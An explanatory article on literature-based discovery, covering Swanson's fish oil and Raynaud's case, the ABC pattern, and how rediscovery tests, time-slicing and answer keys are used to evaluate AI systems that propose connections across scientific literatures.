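# Verifying AI-generated syntheses of scientific literatures too large for any human to read

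## What a cross-literature claim is and what checking it involves

Literature-based discovery is the search for connections that published papers imply when taken together but that none of them states. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, started the field in 1986 while studying Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. A few papers had reported that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood. Other papers, unrelated to Raynaud's, had reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous. Nobody had connected the two findings in print until Swanson did so and proposed that fish oil might help these patients. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first trial to show a benefit, according to *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996).

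AI systems now read thousands of papers and report connections that no single paper contains. These reports consist of cross-literature claims, which are statements that depend on combining findings from papers that do not cite or discuss each other. The person who must decide whether to rely on these claims, here called the overseer, cannot read all of those papers.

The fish oil case also shows why ordinary library work does not find such connections. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 articles on how similar blood changes might relieve Raynaud's. Virtually none of the articles in one group cited any in the other. Later authors had not cited the two groups together, the two groups did not draw on the same earlier papers, and their index terms showed no statistical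 association. Swanson found the connection by trial and error, and suspected that the general problem of finding such connections might be "inherently and peculiarly difficult".

### Undiscovered public knowledge and the ABC pattern

Swanson called what he had found "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning that every component is in print but the whole is unknown. Swanson and Smalheiser set two conditions for it. The two bodies of papers must be complementary, so that combining them yields something that neither yields alone. They must also be noninteractive, which means that neither cites the other and no third paper cites both. The second condition concerns only the printed record. A rheumatologist may well have thought of fish oil in 1980 without publishing the idea, and there is no way to find out.

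An undrawn conclusion is only one form such knowledge can take. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) also lists hidden refutations and the combined weight of many weak pieces of evidence. Hidden refutations matter a good deal for checking, because specialisation can hide a paper that refutes a claim just as it can hide a useful connection, and the person checking the claim is no more likely than anyone else to find that paper by chance.

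The inference in the fish oil case has become the standard one in the field and is called the ABC pattern. Some papers link A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity) and others link B to C (Raynaud's disease), so A may be linked to C. There are usually several Bs. Swanson also used fish oil's effect on platelet clumping, and a later proposal that magnesium deficiency plays a part in migraine rested on eleven separate intermediate connections.

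Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, distinguish two ways of using the pattern. In open discovery the user supplies only A, and the system looks for Bs and then for Cs that nobody has yet connected to it. This generates hypotheses. In closed discovery the user supplies both A and C and the system looks for Bs that could join them, which amounts to gathering support for a hunch somebody already has. (The letters are only labels. In an open search that starts from the disease, Raynaud's is the A.)

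It is not settled whether Swanson used open or closed discovery. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes a search that ran from Raynaud's to papers on blood factors and from there to fish oil, which looks like open discovery. But *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states outright that Swanson did not use the open model in the classic cases. Both descriptions may be partly right if he searched by trial and error. The difference matters to anyone who takes the fish oil case as proof that the method works, because finding a link between two given topics is far easier than picking the right second topic out of thousands.

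A starting concept, A, can lead to many endpoints. If each concept had published links to 100 others, there would be up to 10,000 two-step paths from A and up to a million three-step paths. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter on *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, argued that many real connections need the longer chain, in which A causes one blood change, that change causes another, and only the second affects C. They granted that this would expand the number of possible hypotheses but thought the diversity might be a good thing.

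### From title words to agents

The early tools did very little text analysis. Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, listed the words that appeared both in the titles of all papers on A and in the titles of all papers on C. A stoplist filtered out about 5,000 uninformative words, and a human expert reviewed the rest. Swanson and Smalheiser did not expect to automate this review, since recognising a meaningful link took "a high level of subject expertise".

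Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, credits Gordon and Lindsay with moving from titles to abstracts in 1996. Weeber's group later replaced raw words with entries from a large medical thesaurus, so that synonyms counted as one concept and "blood pressure" was not split into "blood" and "pressure". More text did not always help. Thilakaratne and colleagues cite one report that titles alone gave better results than abstracts, and another that full text gave better results than titles and abstracts.

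All of these methods rely on co-occurrence, so they record that two terms appear together but not how the terms relate. A paper with "fish oil" and "viscosity" in its title could have found a rise, a fall or no effect. Later methods extract triples of subject, relation and object from sentences, such as "fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity". The program SemRep does this for medical text, and *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* uses its output as the benchmark for a newer method of finding A–B and B–C links. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four practitioners writing for the OECD, describe a refinement called Influence Search, which weights each relation by how many documents discuss it and how much their authors hedged.

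Language models changed the input and also the output, from a ranked list of term pairs to a written hypothesis with an argument attached. According to Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, most such systems retrieve some papers and have the model write a hypothesis conditioned on them. They consider these systems more flexible than the co-occurrence methods, but often less interpretable and less grounded in evidence. Arrowsmith users could see exactly why a pair had come up from the shared word and the titles that contained it.

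Kosmos, an agent system from Edison Scientific, illustrates the current scale. The user supplies a dataset and a research objective. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 full-length papers across 36 literature-search tasks and executes 42,000 lines of analysis code, in at most 12 hours. After each cycle, the system adds summaries of the results to a shared store and uses them to plan the next tasks. Even the system itself therefore relies heavily on summaries to connect one batch of papers to another. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis. Outside scientists who checked a sample of these statements found about four in five accurate.

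### How much reading it would take

To estimate how much human labour a run replaces, Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a full paper and works 174 hours a month. Fifteen minutes is short for checking a paper, but even at that rate, following up half a day of machine time by reading 1,500 papers would take 375 hours, or a little over two months of full-time work.

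On the same assumptions, no one could read even one year of the wider literature. The Association of American Universities quotes the US National Science Board's count of 3.5 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024. *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*, from the US government's science statistics centre (NCSES), gives a figure of 3.3 million for 2023, which excludes journals without substantive peer review. Reading 3.5 million articles would take 875,000 hours, or about 420 working years. A full-time reader would finish about 8,350 a year, roughly a quarter of one per cent of that year's output.

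Reading the papers is also less work than comparing them, because a cross-literature claim concerns a combination of papers. Swanson's two groups, of 25 and 34 articles, gave him 850 pairs to compare. A set of 1,500 papers has about 1.1 million pairs. Doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which is why Swanson and Smalheiser remarked that the real information explosion may lie in unnoticed connections and not in sheer quantity.

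### Five questions about one claim

An overseer can make progress in checking a single claim without reading 3.5 million papers. Judging whether the claim is good means answering five questions that require quite different kinds of work.

1. Are the findings really in the cited papers? Somebody has to open the fish oil papers and see whether the researchers measured viscosity, in whom, at what dose, and how firmly they put the result. A statement that claims no more than its sources support is faithful to them.
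2. Are those findings right? Researchers can report a result honestly and still be wrong. The usual test is replication, which means repeating the study to see whether the finding holds.
3. Does the inference hold? Fish oil may lower viscosity and Raynaud's patients may have viscous blood, but the thick blood could be a by-product of the disease, in which case thinning it would do nothing for them.
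4. Is the connection new? Someone may have published it already, perhaps under other terms or in another field.
5. Is it true? Does fish oil in fact help people with Raynaud's?

A claim can pass some of these and fail others. A well-established fact fails only the fourth, and a lucky guess can be true even if it rests on misquoted papers. The difficult case for an overseer is a claim that passes the first three but is false. One of the examples in Swanson and Smalheiser shows how this could happen. Clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Their search of indirect links also found a path by which the drug could worsen patients' cognitive problems. Both paths could be sound, but neither gives the net effect on a patient, so a system that reported only one could mislead even if it cited every source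 correctly.

In one of the eleven chains in the magnesium and migraine case, magnesium *can* inhibit spreading depression, a wave of suppressed activity in the cortex, and spreading depression *may* be implicated in migraine. Another chain goes through epilepsy, which earlier researchers had *associated* with migraine. These three links differ in strength, and a synthesis that drops the hedges makes each chain read like a mechanism.

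The questions also differ in how much reading they require. For the first and third, an overseer needs the cited papers and some expertise, so the work grows with the length of the argument and hardly at all with the size of the literature. A connection is new only if no paper anywhere already contains it, so checking novelty involves all the papers the overseer has not read, as does checking that no published result contradicts the connection. When the claim is about what a treatment does to patients, reading cannot settle whether it is true, and a trial is needed.

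Deciding whether a claim is worth testing is separate from deciding whether it is true. Swanson and Smalheiser brought two literatures together to call attention to an unnoticed association "that may be worth investigating", and did not offer the ABC pattern as proof. A hypothesis with a one-in-twenty chance of being right can deserve a cheap experiment if the disease is bad enough, but nobody should treat patients based on it. Other claims are quite likely true but not very interesting. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19, and the claim that similar steroids also help. They see a general trade-off in which hypotheses that depart further from current knowledge are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. A system tuned to surprise its users will therefore tend to give the overseer more false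 claims.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Even an accurate checker can approve mostly false claims if few of the candidates it checks are right. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidate connections, pairs of concepts that it proposes as linked, and 20 of them are right. The base rate, the share that is right before checking, is 2 per cent. A checker that gives the correct verdict on 90 per cent of both right and wrong candidates will accept 18 of the 20 right ones and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Its recall, the share of right connections that it accepts, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of accepted connections that are right, is 18 out of 116, or about 16 per cent.

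If a better system produces 200 right candidates in the 1,000, the same checker's precision rises to 69 per cent (it approves 180 right candidates and 80 wrong ones), although the checker has not improved. An overseer told that a checking method is "90 per cent accurate" therefore also needs the base rate to estimate how many of the approved claims are right.

A stricter checker can have higher precision but lower recall. If it accepts only half of the right candidates and one in a hundred of the wrong ones, then in the first example it accepts 10 of each, so precision and recall are both about 50 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the overseer will use the list. Someone choosing which experiments to run may not mind missing half of the good ideas, but someone searching for a drug's dangerous side effects probably would.

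Calculating either precision or recall requires knowing which candidates are right. One can estimate precision by investigating a sample of the accepted claims, though this is slow and somewhat expensive. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires counting the right connections that the system missed, and no list of these exists for an open scientific question.

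## Testing a system on past discoveries

For questions that science has since settled, history supplies part of the list of right connections. A tester can wind the literature back to a date before a known discovery, run the system on what is left, and see whether the discovery comes out. This is a rediscovery test. (Most papers in the field call it "replication", though nobody repeats a study.)

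Swanson's fish oil case was the natural first target. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, reported that they had reproduced the discovery with computer-based search methods. Lindsay and Gordon's follow-up, *Literature-Based Discovery by Lexical Statistics*, used statistics such as word-frequency counts to look for hidden connections in MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers. Rediscovery has remained the field's most common test.

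### The test step by step

In *LION LBD*, Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe how they tested a system they built for cancer researchers. For each past discovery linking some A to some C, they kept only the abstracts published up to five years before the discovery and removed any that mentioned A and C together. They then gave the system only A, had it rank everything it could connect to A through some intermediate B, and recorded where C ranked.

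The team used ten discoveries. Five were Swanson's. They left out his fish oil discovery because the system had no category that covered fish oil. The other five came from a survey of cancer papers from 2006 to 2016, which yielded 50 candidates. The team kept 16 for which each half of the chain had at least 100 earlier papers and the whole chain had few or none. Project members then dropped those that looked too obvious or not new enough. Every cancer target was therefore one that the ABC pattern could reach in principle, so the test can't show how many discoveries the pattern cannot reach.

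The system found C in all ten cases, but a single query could return up to 137,522 candidates from a database of only about 195,000 concepts, and a list that long would probably include C by chance. C's rank in the list matters more, and it depended heavily on the scoring formula.

Pyysalo and colleagues tried 48 formulas. For the cancer discoveries, the median rank of C ranged from 15 with the best formula to more than 118,000 with the worst. The formula that did best on Swanson's discoveries had a median rank of 5 on those but 125 on the cancer discoveries. After seeing how all 48 did on both sets, they released the system with a formula whose median ranks were 29 on the cancer discoveries and 6 on Swanson's. That is a sensible way to choose a default, but it left no separate discoveries on which to test the chosen formula.

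A median rank of 29 also means a user would typically read 28 other proposals before reaching the known one, and the test doesn't score any of them. Pyysalo and colleagues checked 50 proposals that a user would be likely to see by hand, and judged 17 to be potential new connections. The most common fault was that experts already knew of a direct link between A and the proposed C. "Potential" is a weak standard, and the other 33 would have taken a user time to read, but this hand check is a better measure of the system's usefulness than the ten successes.

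### A handful of famous targets

Ten targets is a lot by the standards of the field. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, complains that researchers have relied on the same few discoveries for three decades, mainly fish oil and magnesium, and compares this to treating a clinical study of a few patients as conclusive. A perfect score on five targets is compatible with missing nearly half of all such discoveries, since a system that finds 55 per cent of them would still get all five about one time in twenty. Even this calculation assumes that the five are a random sample, but researchers did not choose them at random.

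The test discoveries are famous because literature-based discovery found them. Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues (2024), in *Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, point out that this favours methods resembling Swanson's, which are good at finding discoveries of this kind. They also describe a slower form of tuning, in which one team designs a system to improve on an older one and tests it on the same few targets. This can inflate the scores without anyone cheating, because builders who know that the answer is magnesium, for example, keep adjusting the system until it finds magnesium.

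### The right answer for a wrong reason

Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, ran the test on seven past discoveries and examined the linking terms as well as the answers. Their system used relations that SemRep had extracted from MEDLINE abstracts. Without filtering, it connected six of the seven pairs, with between 2 linking terms (Raynaud's and fish oil) and 490 (Alzheimer's disease and oestrogen). It found none for the seventh pair, schizophrenia and an enzyme, because the enzyme appeared in only one extracted relation.

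After the system merged synonyms, the two terms linking Raynaud's to fish oil were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Blood viscosity was not among them, partly because the medical thesaurus lists "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as separate concepts and partly because SemRep missed the relevant statements. A tester who checked only whether fish oil appeared among the candidates for Raynaud's would have recorded a success.

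Preiss and Stevenson then filtered out types of concept that rarely make useful links. This removed both absurd terms, so the system no longer found the connection. It now failed a test it had passed before, even though the filter had improved its reasoning.

Allowing two linking terms in a row brought back sensible routes, including one from fish oil through blood viscosity and pentoxifylline, a drug that doctors use for Raynaud's. But even with the filter on, there were 510 such routes between the two concepts, and somebody would have to pick out the good ones. A rediscovery test is much more useful if the tester reads the route, but that takes the expert judgement that an automatic test is supposed to save.

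### Time-slicing

Time-slicing tests a system against everything published after a cutoff date, instead of the handful of famous discoveries. Hristovski and colleagues introduced it in 2001, and Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt formalized it in 2009. Henry and McInnes (2019), in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery*, followed that formal procedure and used the same cutoff, 1 January 2000. They gave their ranking methods only papers from before the cutoff. They drew 200 starting terms at random, 50 each from clinical drugs, pharmacological substances, diseases and symptoms, and paired each with every other term in the vocabulary. They discarded pairs whose terms had already appeared together before the cutoff. A remaining pair counted as right if its terms appeared together afterwards and wrong if they never did.

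The later papers thus serve as an answer key for the usual measures. Precision at k is the share of the top k candidates that are in the key. Recall is the share of the key that the system proposed. Average precision also takes account of order. *Supplementary Document for 'Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based discovery'*, by Crichton, Baker and colleagues, defines it as the precision at each correct candidate's rank, averaged over those candidates. The mean of this over many starting terms gives one number for a whole system.

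In this invented example, a system starts from Raynaud's disease with a cutoff at the end of 1985 and proposes ten candidates. The last column gives the verdict of an imaginary specialist who knows the truth about every candidate.

| Rank | Candidate | Appears with Raynaud's in a later paper? | Specialist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | questionnaires | yes | trivial |
| 2 | fish oil | yes | right |
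| 3 | drug P | no | right, but nobody has tested it yet |
| 4 | enzyme Q | yes | wrong: the paper looked for a link and found none |
| 5 | set of teeth | no | wrong |
| 6 | drug R | yes | right |
| 7 | gene S | no | wrong |
| 8 | hormone T | no | wrong |
| 9 | hospital costs | yes | trivial |
| 10 | protein U | no | wrong |

Three of the top five candidates are in the key, so precision at 5 is 60 per cent. Five of the ten are in it, so precision at 10 is 50 per cent. If the later papers contain 20 new pairings with Raynaud's in all, recall is 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. The correct candidates are at ranks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, where precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/9. The average of these is 0.79.

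The specialist would accept only fish oil and drug P among the first system's top five, a precision at 5 of 40 per cent. A second system might have fish oil, drug P, drug R, gene S and protein U in its top five. Its precision at 5 would be 40 per cent by the key and 60 per cent by the specialist's judgement. Scoring by the key therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order, even though every entry in the key accurately records what later papers mentioned.

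Time-slicing and rediscovery tests can also give conflicting results for a real system. Preiss and Stevenson ran both, with a cutoff at the end of 2005 and an answer key of about 1.2 million new pairs from the following decade. On the time-sliced test, a filter that drops links between pairs of heavily connected concepts had the best combination of precision and recall, though its precision was still far below 1 per cent. On the seven past discoveries, the same filter removed every route from Alzheimer's disease to oestrogen and to indomethacin, even with two linking terms allowed. There had been hundreds of routes to each before filtering.

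### What the answer key counts as a discovery

An answer key can list two terms as a discovery whenever they appear near each other, or only when a program has extracted a stated relation between them. Henry and McInnes compared ranking methods on both kinds of key.

The simplest method, which counts the different Bs that join A and C, did best by a wide margin against the co-occurrence key. Linking set association, which compares everything that appears with A to everything that appears with C, did only slightly better than a random ordering. Against the key of extracted relations, which Sybrandt and Safro had built with SemRep, linking set association came first and the simple count second, so a developer who tested on only one key could have rejected the method that did best on the other.

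Both keys have faults that could produce this. The co-occurrence key includes nearly every real relation but also a lot of noise. For example, it counts the pairing of "scar of the tonsil" and "age differences" as a discovery. The relation key is cleaner but misses more, since SemRep finds only 55 to 70 per cent of stated relations, depending on the type. The relation key also makes the task unrealistically easy, because half of its pairs are right, against about 9 in 10,000 in the co-occurrence key. The first terms of its highly cited right pairs occur on average about 987,000 times in the earlier literature, and those of its wrong pairs about 83,000 times, so a method that favours common words would probably do well. More than half of the supposedly new pairs had appeared together in MEDLINE before the cutoff. Henry and McInnes say they cannot tell whether the differences come from the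 methods or from the keys.

Neither answer key can include a connection that nobody has studied yet. Preiss and Stevenson give this as one reason for low precision, and add that some true connections are never published because everyone considers them obvious. Leaving out unstudied connections is the more serious problem, because literature-based discovery exists to find what researchers overlook. A time-sliced score measures how well a system predicts what researchers will write about within the window, and they write about fashionable subjects. A neglected connection counts as an error until somebody publishes on it.

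Trivial pairs push scores the other way. Moreau and colleagues give examples from MEDLINE in which Alzheimer's disease is paired with "elderly" and Ebola virus with professional burnout. Pyysalo and colleagues tried time-slicing but abandoned it because they could not separate such pairs from biologically meaningful ones. Moreau and colleagues conclude that an answer key built from co-occurrences measures how well a system predicts co-occurrences, which seems right.

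### Better answer keys

In 2023, Moreau proposed that journals stop accepting papers that test on a few famous discoveries and require time-slicing as a minimum. In the longer run, Moreau wanted the community to pay for large hand-labelled sets of discoveries and hold competitions on them, as machine translation researchers do. Several people would label each item, because specialists disagree about what counts as a discovery.

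The following year, Moreau and colleagues tried an automatic substitute. They reasoned that a real discovery prompts many new papers. For each pair of MEDLINE index terms, they counted the papers per year that carried both and smoothed the counts over several years. They then converted the counts into a measure of association that corrects for how common each term is, and looked for an exceptional jump from one year to the next. They tested the method on 12 well-dated discoveries about neurodegenerative disease, and the best version found a jump within three years of the true date for 8 of them.

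Moreau and colleagues tested whether surges make a better answer key by comparing 9,092 surging pairs with the 9,092 most frequent pairs. One of them labelled 400 of these pairs using Google Scholar, without knowing which list each came from. In random samples from each list, excluding doubtful cases, 44 per cent of the surging pairs were discoveries, against 30 per cent of the frequent ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was more convincing among the top 100 of each list, at 38 per cent against 18. The new key is therefore probably better than the old one, but more than half of its clear-cut entries are still not discoveries. The researchers call the result disappointing.

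The method is also biased against discoveries in small research communities, because it ignores any pair with fewer than 100 joint papers and these discoveries may never get that many. Moreau and colleagues concede that rare relations are more likely to be overlooked and may be the ones that matter most.

Tyagin and Safro (2024), in *Dyport*, took their answer key from expert-curated databases, keeping only pairs that also appear together in a MEDLINE abstract, so that each has a date. They tested the same model, trained on papers up to 2015, against three keys. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random right pair above a random wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The model scored 0.886 on pairs that SemRep had extracted from the literature, 0.715 on the curated pairs, and 0.579 on curated pairs that matched no abstract. The last group had no dates, so there was no date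 cutoff. The same model could therefore look very good or nearly useless, depending on which key was used.

The gap depends on the subject. The score for pairs of genes fell from 0.858 to 0.612 between the first two keys, while the score for pairs of organic chemicals rose slightly. Any overall score therefore also depends on the mix of subjects in the key.

Tyagin and Safro also weighted each pair by importance, based on its citations and its influence on later connections. The models they tested did worse on important pairs than on unimportant ones, and the drop was especially large for some of the better models. An average over all pairs will therefore overstate how well a system performs for users who care mainly about the important ones.

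### Leakage in language models

All of these tests are valid only if the system had no access to the answer. For a system like LION LBD, testers can ensure this by filtering a database by date. But Tyagin and Safro report that some papers tested systems on discoveries that were already in the training data, so the systems only had to look them up. The date of a discovery can also be uncertain. Researchers found the approximate location of the Huntington's disease gene in 1983 and identified the gene itself in 1993, so a tester who used the later date would give the system most of the answer.

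A language model trained on the modern web can propose fish oil for Raynaud's without inferring anything, because its training data describes the discovery many times. Giving it only papers from before 1986 or telling it to ignore later knowledge does not prevent this. The answer alone does not show whether the model inferred the link or remembered it. The classic rediscovery targets are therefore useless for testing such models, as is any time-sliced key that predates the model's training cutoff.

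The most direct remedy is to test on papers published after the training data ends. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combines this with sandboxed search, in which the model can search only a closed collection, not the open web. The collection holds 10.6 million relations from 8.9 million papers, all from before 2024. The test set is 177 relations about diabetes that first appeared in 2024, in highly ranked journals. Yang and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, partly because it was cheap and partly to avoid contamination.

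The model gets two concepts, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina), and has to choose which of 12 types of relation connects them. The best version of the agent, which searches the collection and criticises its own proposals, matched the published relation 38 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the same model without any search. A simpler set-up that only pasted relevant articles into the prompt reached 43 per cent.

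These scores are not very impressive. The scheme allows only three types of relation between a chemical and a disease (associated with, causes, treats), so guessing among them would be right about a third of the time on those pairs. The question also names both concepts, as in closed discovery, so the model can infer that a connection exists. And a relation counts as "new" if that particular relation is absent from the collection, even if the two concepts were already linked in another way.

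The sandbox blocks access to later documents but does not remove what the model learned in training, so the choice of model matters. The sandbox can also have small gaps. BioVerge takes its concept names and hierarchies from the 2025 versions of reference databases, which can be reorganised in light of later findings. With 177 diabetes relations, this is probably a minor problem, but a tester has to check for it item by item.

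A bigger limitation is that the test goes out of date. Newer models have probably been trained on the 2024 papers, so Yang and colleagues plan regular updates. Each new model can be tested only on papers published since its training ended, often just months of work. Better answer keys don't help, because they take time. In Moreau and colleagues' data, a surge came on average 7.6 years after two terms first appeared together, and by then any current model would have been trained on papers about it.

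### Scoring AI-written theories against later papers

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole theories. Its system, Theorizer, reads up to 100 papers on a question about AI research and writes theories of one or two laws, each with a statement of where it should hold. It produced 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. The test used papers from July to December 2025, which came after both the reported cutoff of the underlying model, GPT-4.1 (June 2024), and the latest papers Theorizer could search (June 2025).

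A law rarely matches a later paper word for word, so scoring takes several steps. A language model first turns each law into about five specific predictions. For each prediction, it specifies what comparison a paper must report to count as a test and which results would support or contradict the prediction. A search tool then finds recent papers that might be relevant, and a model judges whether each one supports the prediction, contradicts it or does not test it. Precision here is the share of supporting papers among those that support or contradict a prediction. Jansen and colleagues define recall as the share of laws that at least one later paper tests, which is closer to coverage than to recall in the usual sense.

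The researchers had Theorizer write some theories for accuracy and others for novelty, and compared both sets with theories GPT-4.1 wrote from memory alone.

| Aim and source of theory | Precision | Laws with any later test |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 88% | 45% |
| Accurate, with papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novel, from memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novel, with papers | 61% | 16% |

The 90 per cent figure needs some care, because a model that had read nothing for the task scored 88 per cent, which suggests that most of these laws were easy to get right. A model also rated 100 of the accurate laws written with papers, and found that only 36 per cent described an effect that was new compared with those papers. Jansen and colleagues point out that published papers lean towards positive results, so contradicting evidence is harder to find than supporting evidence.

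The novel theories are closer to what an overseer would want to check, and reading the literature clearly helped with those. But the comparison rests on the few novel laws that anyone tested, 121 written with papers and 34 written from memory. The rest, well over 80 per cent of the novel laws, got no score. This is at least fairer than ordinary time-slicing, which would have marked them wrong. GPT-4.1's confidence could not replace the missing evidence, because the model estimated a 67 to 76 per cent chance that its novel laws were true, well above the share that later papers supported.

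The test findings are unlikely to have leaked through training, since the model's cutoff is a full year before the first test papers. They could more easily have leaked through the documents Theorizer read, because AI researchers usually post their papers online before formal publication. A finding dated August 2025 may have been available in the spring, when Theorizer could still read it.

### Unpublished results

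A tester can avoid the problem of publication dates by using an unpublished result. Google's AI Co-Scientist was tested this way with a laboratory's unpublished finding about the tails of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. If the result has not leaked, the final answer cannot be in the system's training data or turn up in a web search.

They can contain most of it, though, because laboratories build on their own earlier papers, give talks and apply for grants. A model that has read about the first four steps of a project may need little insight to propose the fifth. The prompt can also give away the answer if its writer knows the result, since they will tend to mention the facts that turned out to matter and leave out the dead ends. A tester can reduce both problems by searching the laboratory's earlier publications for partial answers and by having someone who does not know the result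 write the prompt. Collecting enough cases is much harder. Few laboratories will share unpublished findings with an AI company or a benchmark builder, and each finding can be used only until it is published. A test on one or two of them has the same statistical weakness as a test on fish oil and magnesium.

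## Why most proposed connections are never confirmed

A rediscovery test may produce the right answer along with a huge number of wrong ones. Applying the ABC pattern to the whole medical literature yields hundreds of millions of candidates, and later papers confirm well under 1 per cent of them. This low base rate limits what checking can achieve.

### How candidates multiply

Preiss and Stevenson generate candidates by squaring a matrix M that has a row and a column for each concept. An entry in M is 1 if some paper links the two concepts and 0 otherwise. Each entry of M² is the number of intermediate concepts B that link concept A to concept C. The new candidates are the pairs with a non-zero entry in M² and a zero in M.

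In this invented example, papers link fish oil to blood viscosity and blood viscosity to Raynaud's disease, but link none of these to tonsillitis. The only candidate connection is between fish oil and Raynaud's. We then add a fifth, very general concept, "patients", which papers link to all the others. The table gives the entries of M² and marks the pairs already linked in M.

| | Fish oil | Blood viscosity | Raynaud's | Tonsillitis | Patients |
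|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | – | 1 (known) | 2 | 1 | 1 (known) |
| Blood viscosity | 1 (known) | – | 1 (known) | 1 | 2 (known) |
| Raynaud's | 2 | 1 (known) | – | 1 | 1 (known) |
| Tonsillitis | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 (known) |
| Patients | 1 (known) | 2 (known) | 1 (known) | 0 (known) | – |

All four pairs that had no direct link are now candidates. Three involve tonsillitis, and their only basis is that papers on all these subjects mention patients. Fish oil and Raynaud's still have the most routes, but one of their two routes also runs through "patients".

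A concept with d links joins d(d − 1)/2 pairs of other concepts, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 links and about 50 million for 10,000. The medical literature has many heavily linked concepts. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a network built from 12.9 million MEDLINE records, 17.5 per cent of which mention "blood". Even an obscure concept is usually linked to at least one very common term, and through it to most of the network. Implied connections are therefore easy to find, and the hard part is deciding which ones to examine.

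### A billion pairs, and what filters remove

Preiss and Stevenson's time-sliced test produced 1.05 billion candidate connections when the only filter was merging synonyms. About one in 2,000 of them appeared in the literature over the following decade.

| Filter, after merging synonyms | Candidates | Found in 2006–2015 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,049 million | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44.1% |
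| Drop 70 types of concept | 387 million | 268,327 | 0.07% | 22.5% |
| The same, plus a stoplist | 388 million | 269,003 | 0.07% | 22.5% |
| Keep only five broad categories | 243 million | 190,072 | 0.08% | 15.9% |
| Drop 70 types, then break links between highly connected concepts | 131 million | 213,193 | 0.16% | 17.9% |

The type filter uses the medical thesaurus, which assigns every concept a type such as "geographic area" or "occupation". Dropping the 70 types that an expert thought unhelpful removed 63 per cent of the candidates, but also 49 per cent of those that later papers confirmed. A stricter filter, which kept only five categories, such as drugs and disorders, removed all 76 routes between migraine and magnesium, a connection Swanson had discovered.

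The stoplist removes individual concepts that very often serve as linking terms. Here it changed almost nothing, probably because the type filter had already removed most of the general terms. Another weakness of hand-compiled stoplists is that the compiler may already know the answer. According to Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye's *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery*, Lindsay and Gordon removed some highly ranked linking terms from their migraine test because they knew these would not lead to magnesium, which someone with an open question would not know.

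The last filter drops a link only if both of its concepts have more links than some threshold. It would drop a link between "patients" and "blood" but keep one between "patients" and a rare enzyme. This filter gave the best precision by far, but it also drops useful links between well-studied subjects, which is why it cut Alzheimer's disease off from oestrogen in the rediscovery test. Ranking by frequency has the opposite fault. It favours common terms and can miss connections through rarer ones, as Sebastian and colleagues point out.

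Even with the best filter, the average concept had 2,232 candidates, and later papers would confirm only about four of them within ten years. Allowing chains with two linking terms makes the confirmed share much smaller. Without the other filters, it added 2.7 billion candidates, of which only 7,938 were confirmed, or one in 338,000. With the best filter, one in 64,000 of the added candidates was confirmed. Preiss and Stevenson recommend the longer chains only for closed discovery, and only after a one-step search has failed.

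Researchers can also use a stricter definition of a link. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, compared six definitions on papers from 2000 to 2005. Treating any two concepts in the same abstract as linked gave 14.6 billion candidates, about 0.005 per cent of which were in the broadest answer key for the next five years. Links based on the grammar of a sentence gave 74 million candidates, 1.2 per cent of which were in the key. The test favours the grammatical methods somewhat, because the same three language-analysis programs supplied both their links and the key.

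Links from abstracts, the loosest definition, produced 18 times as many candidates as links from titles alone, but only about half as many that were in the answer key. A looser definition makes more pairs count as already known, so it can exclude a real discovery whose two terms once shared an abstract.

Much of what a program extracts from papers is background, for example that diabetes occurs in patients. Preiss (2023), in *Avoiding background knowledge*, kept only the statements that seemed to be a paper's own contribution. To find them, Preiss trained a classifier on COVID-19 papers, assuming that a statement in the body of a paper is important if it closely resembles one in the abstract. This filter reduced the candidate connections from 11.7 million to 12,512.

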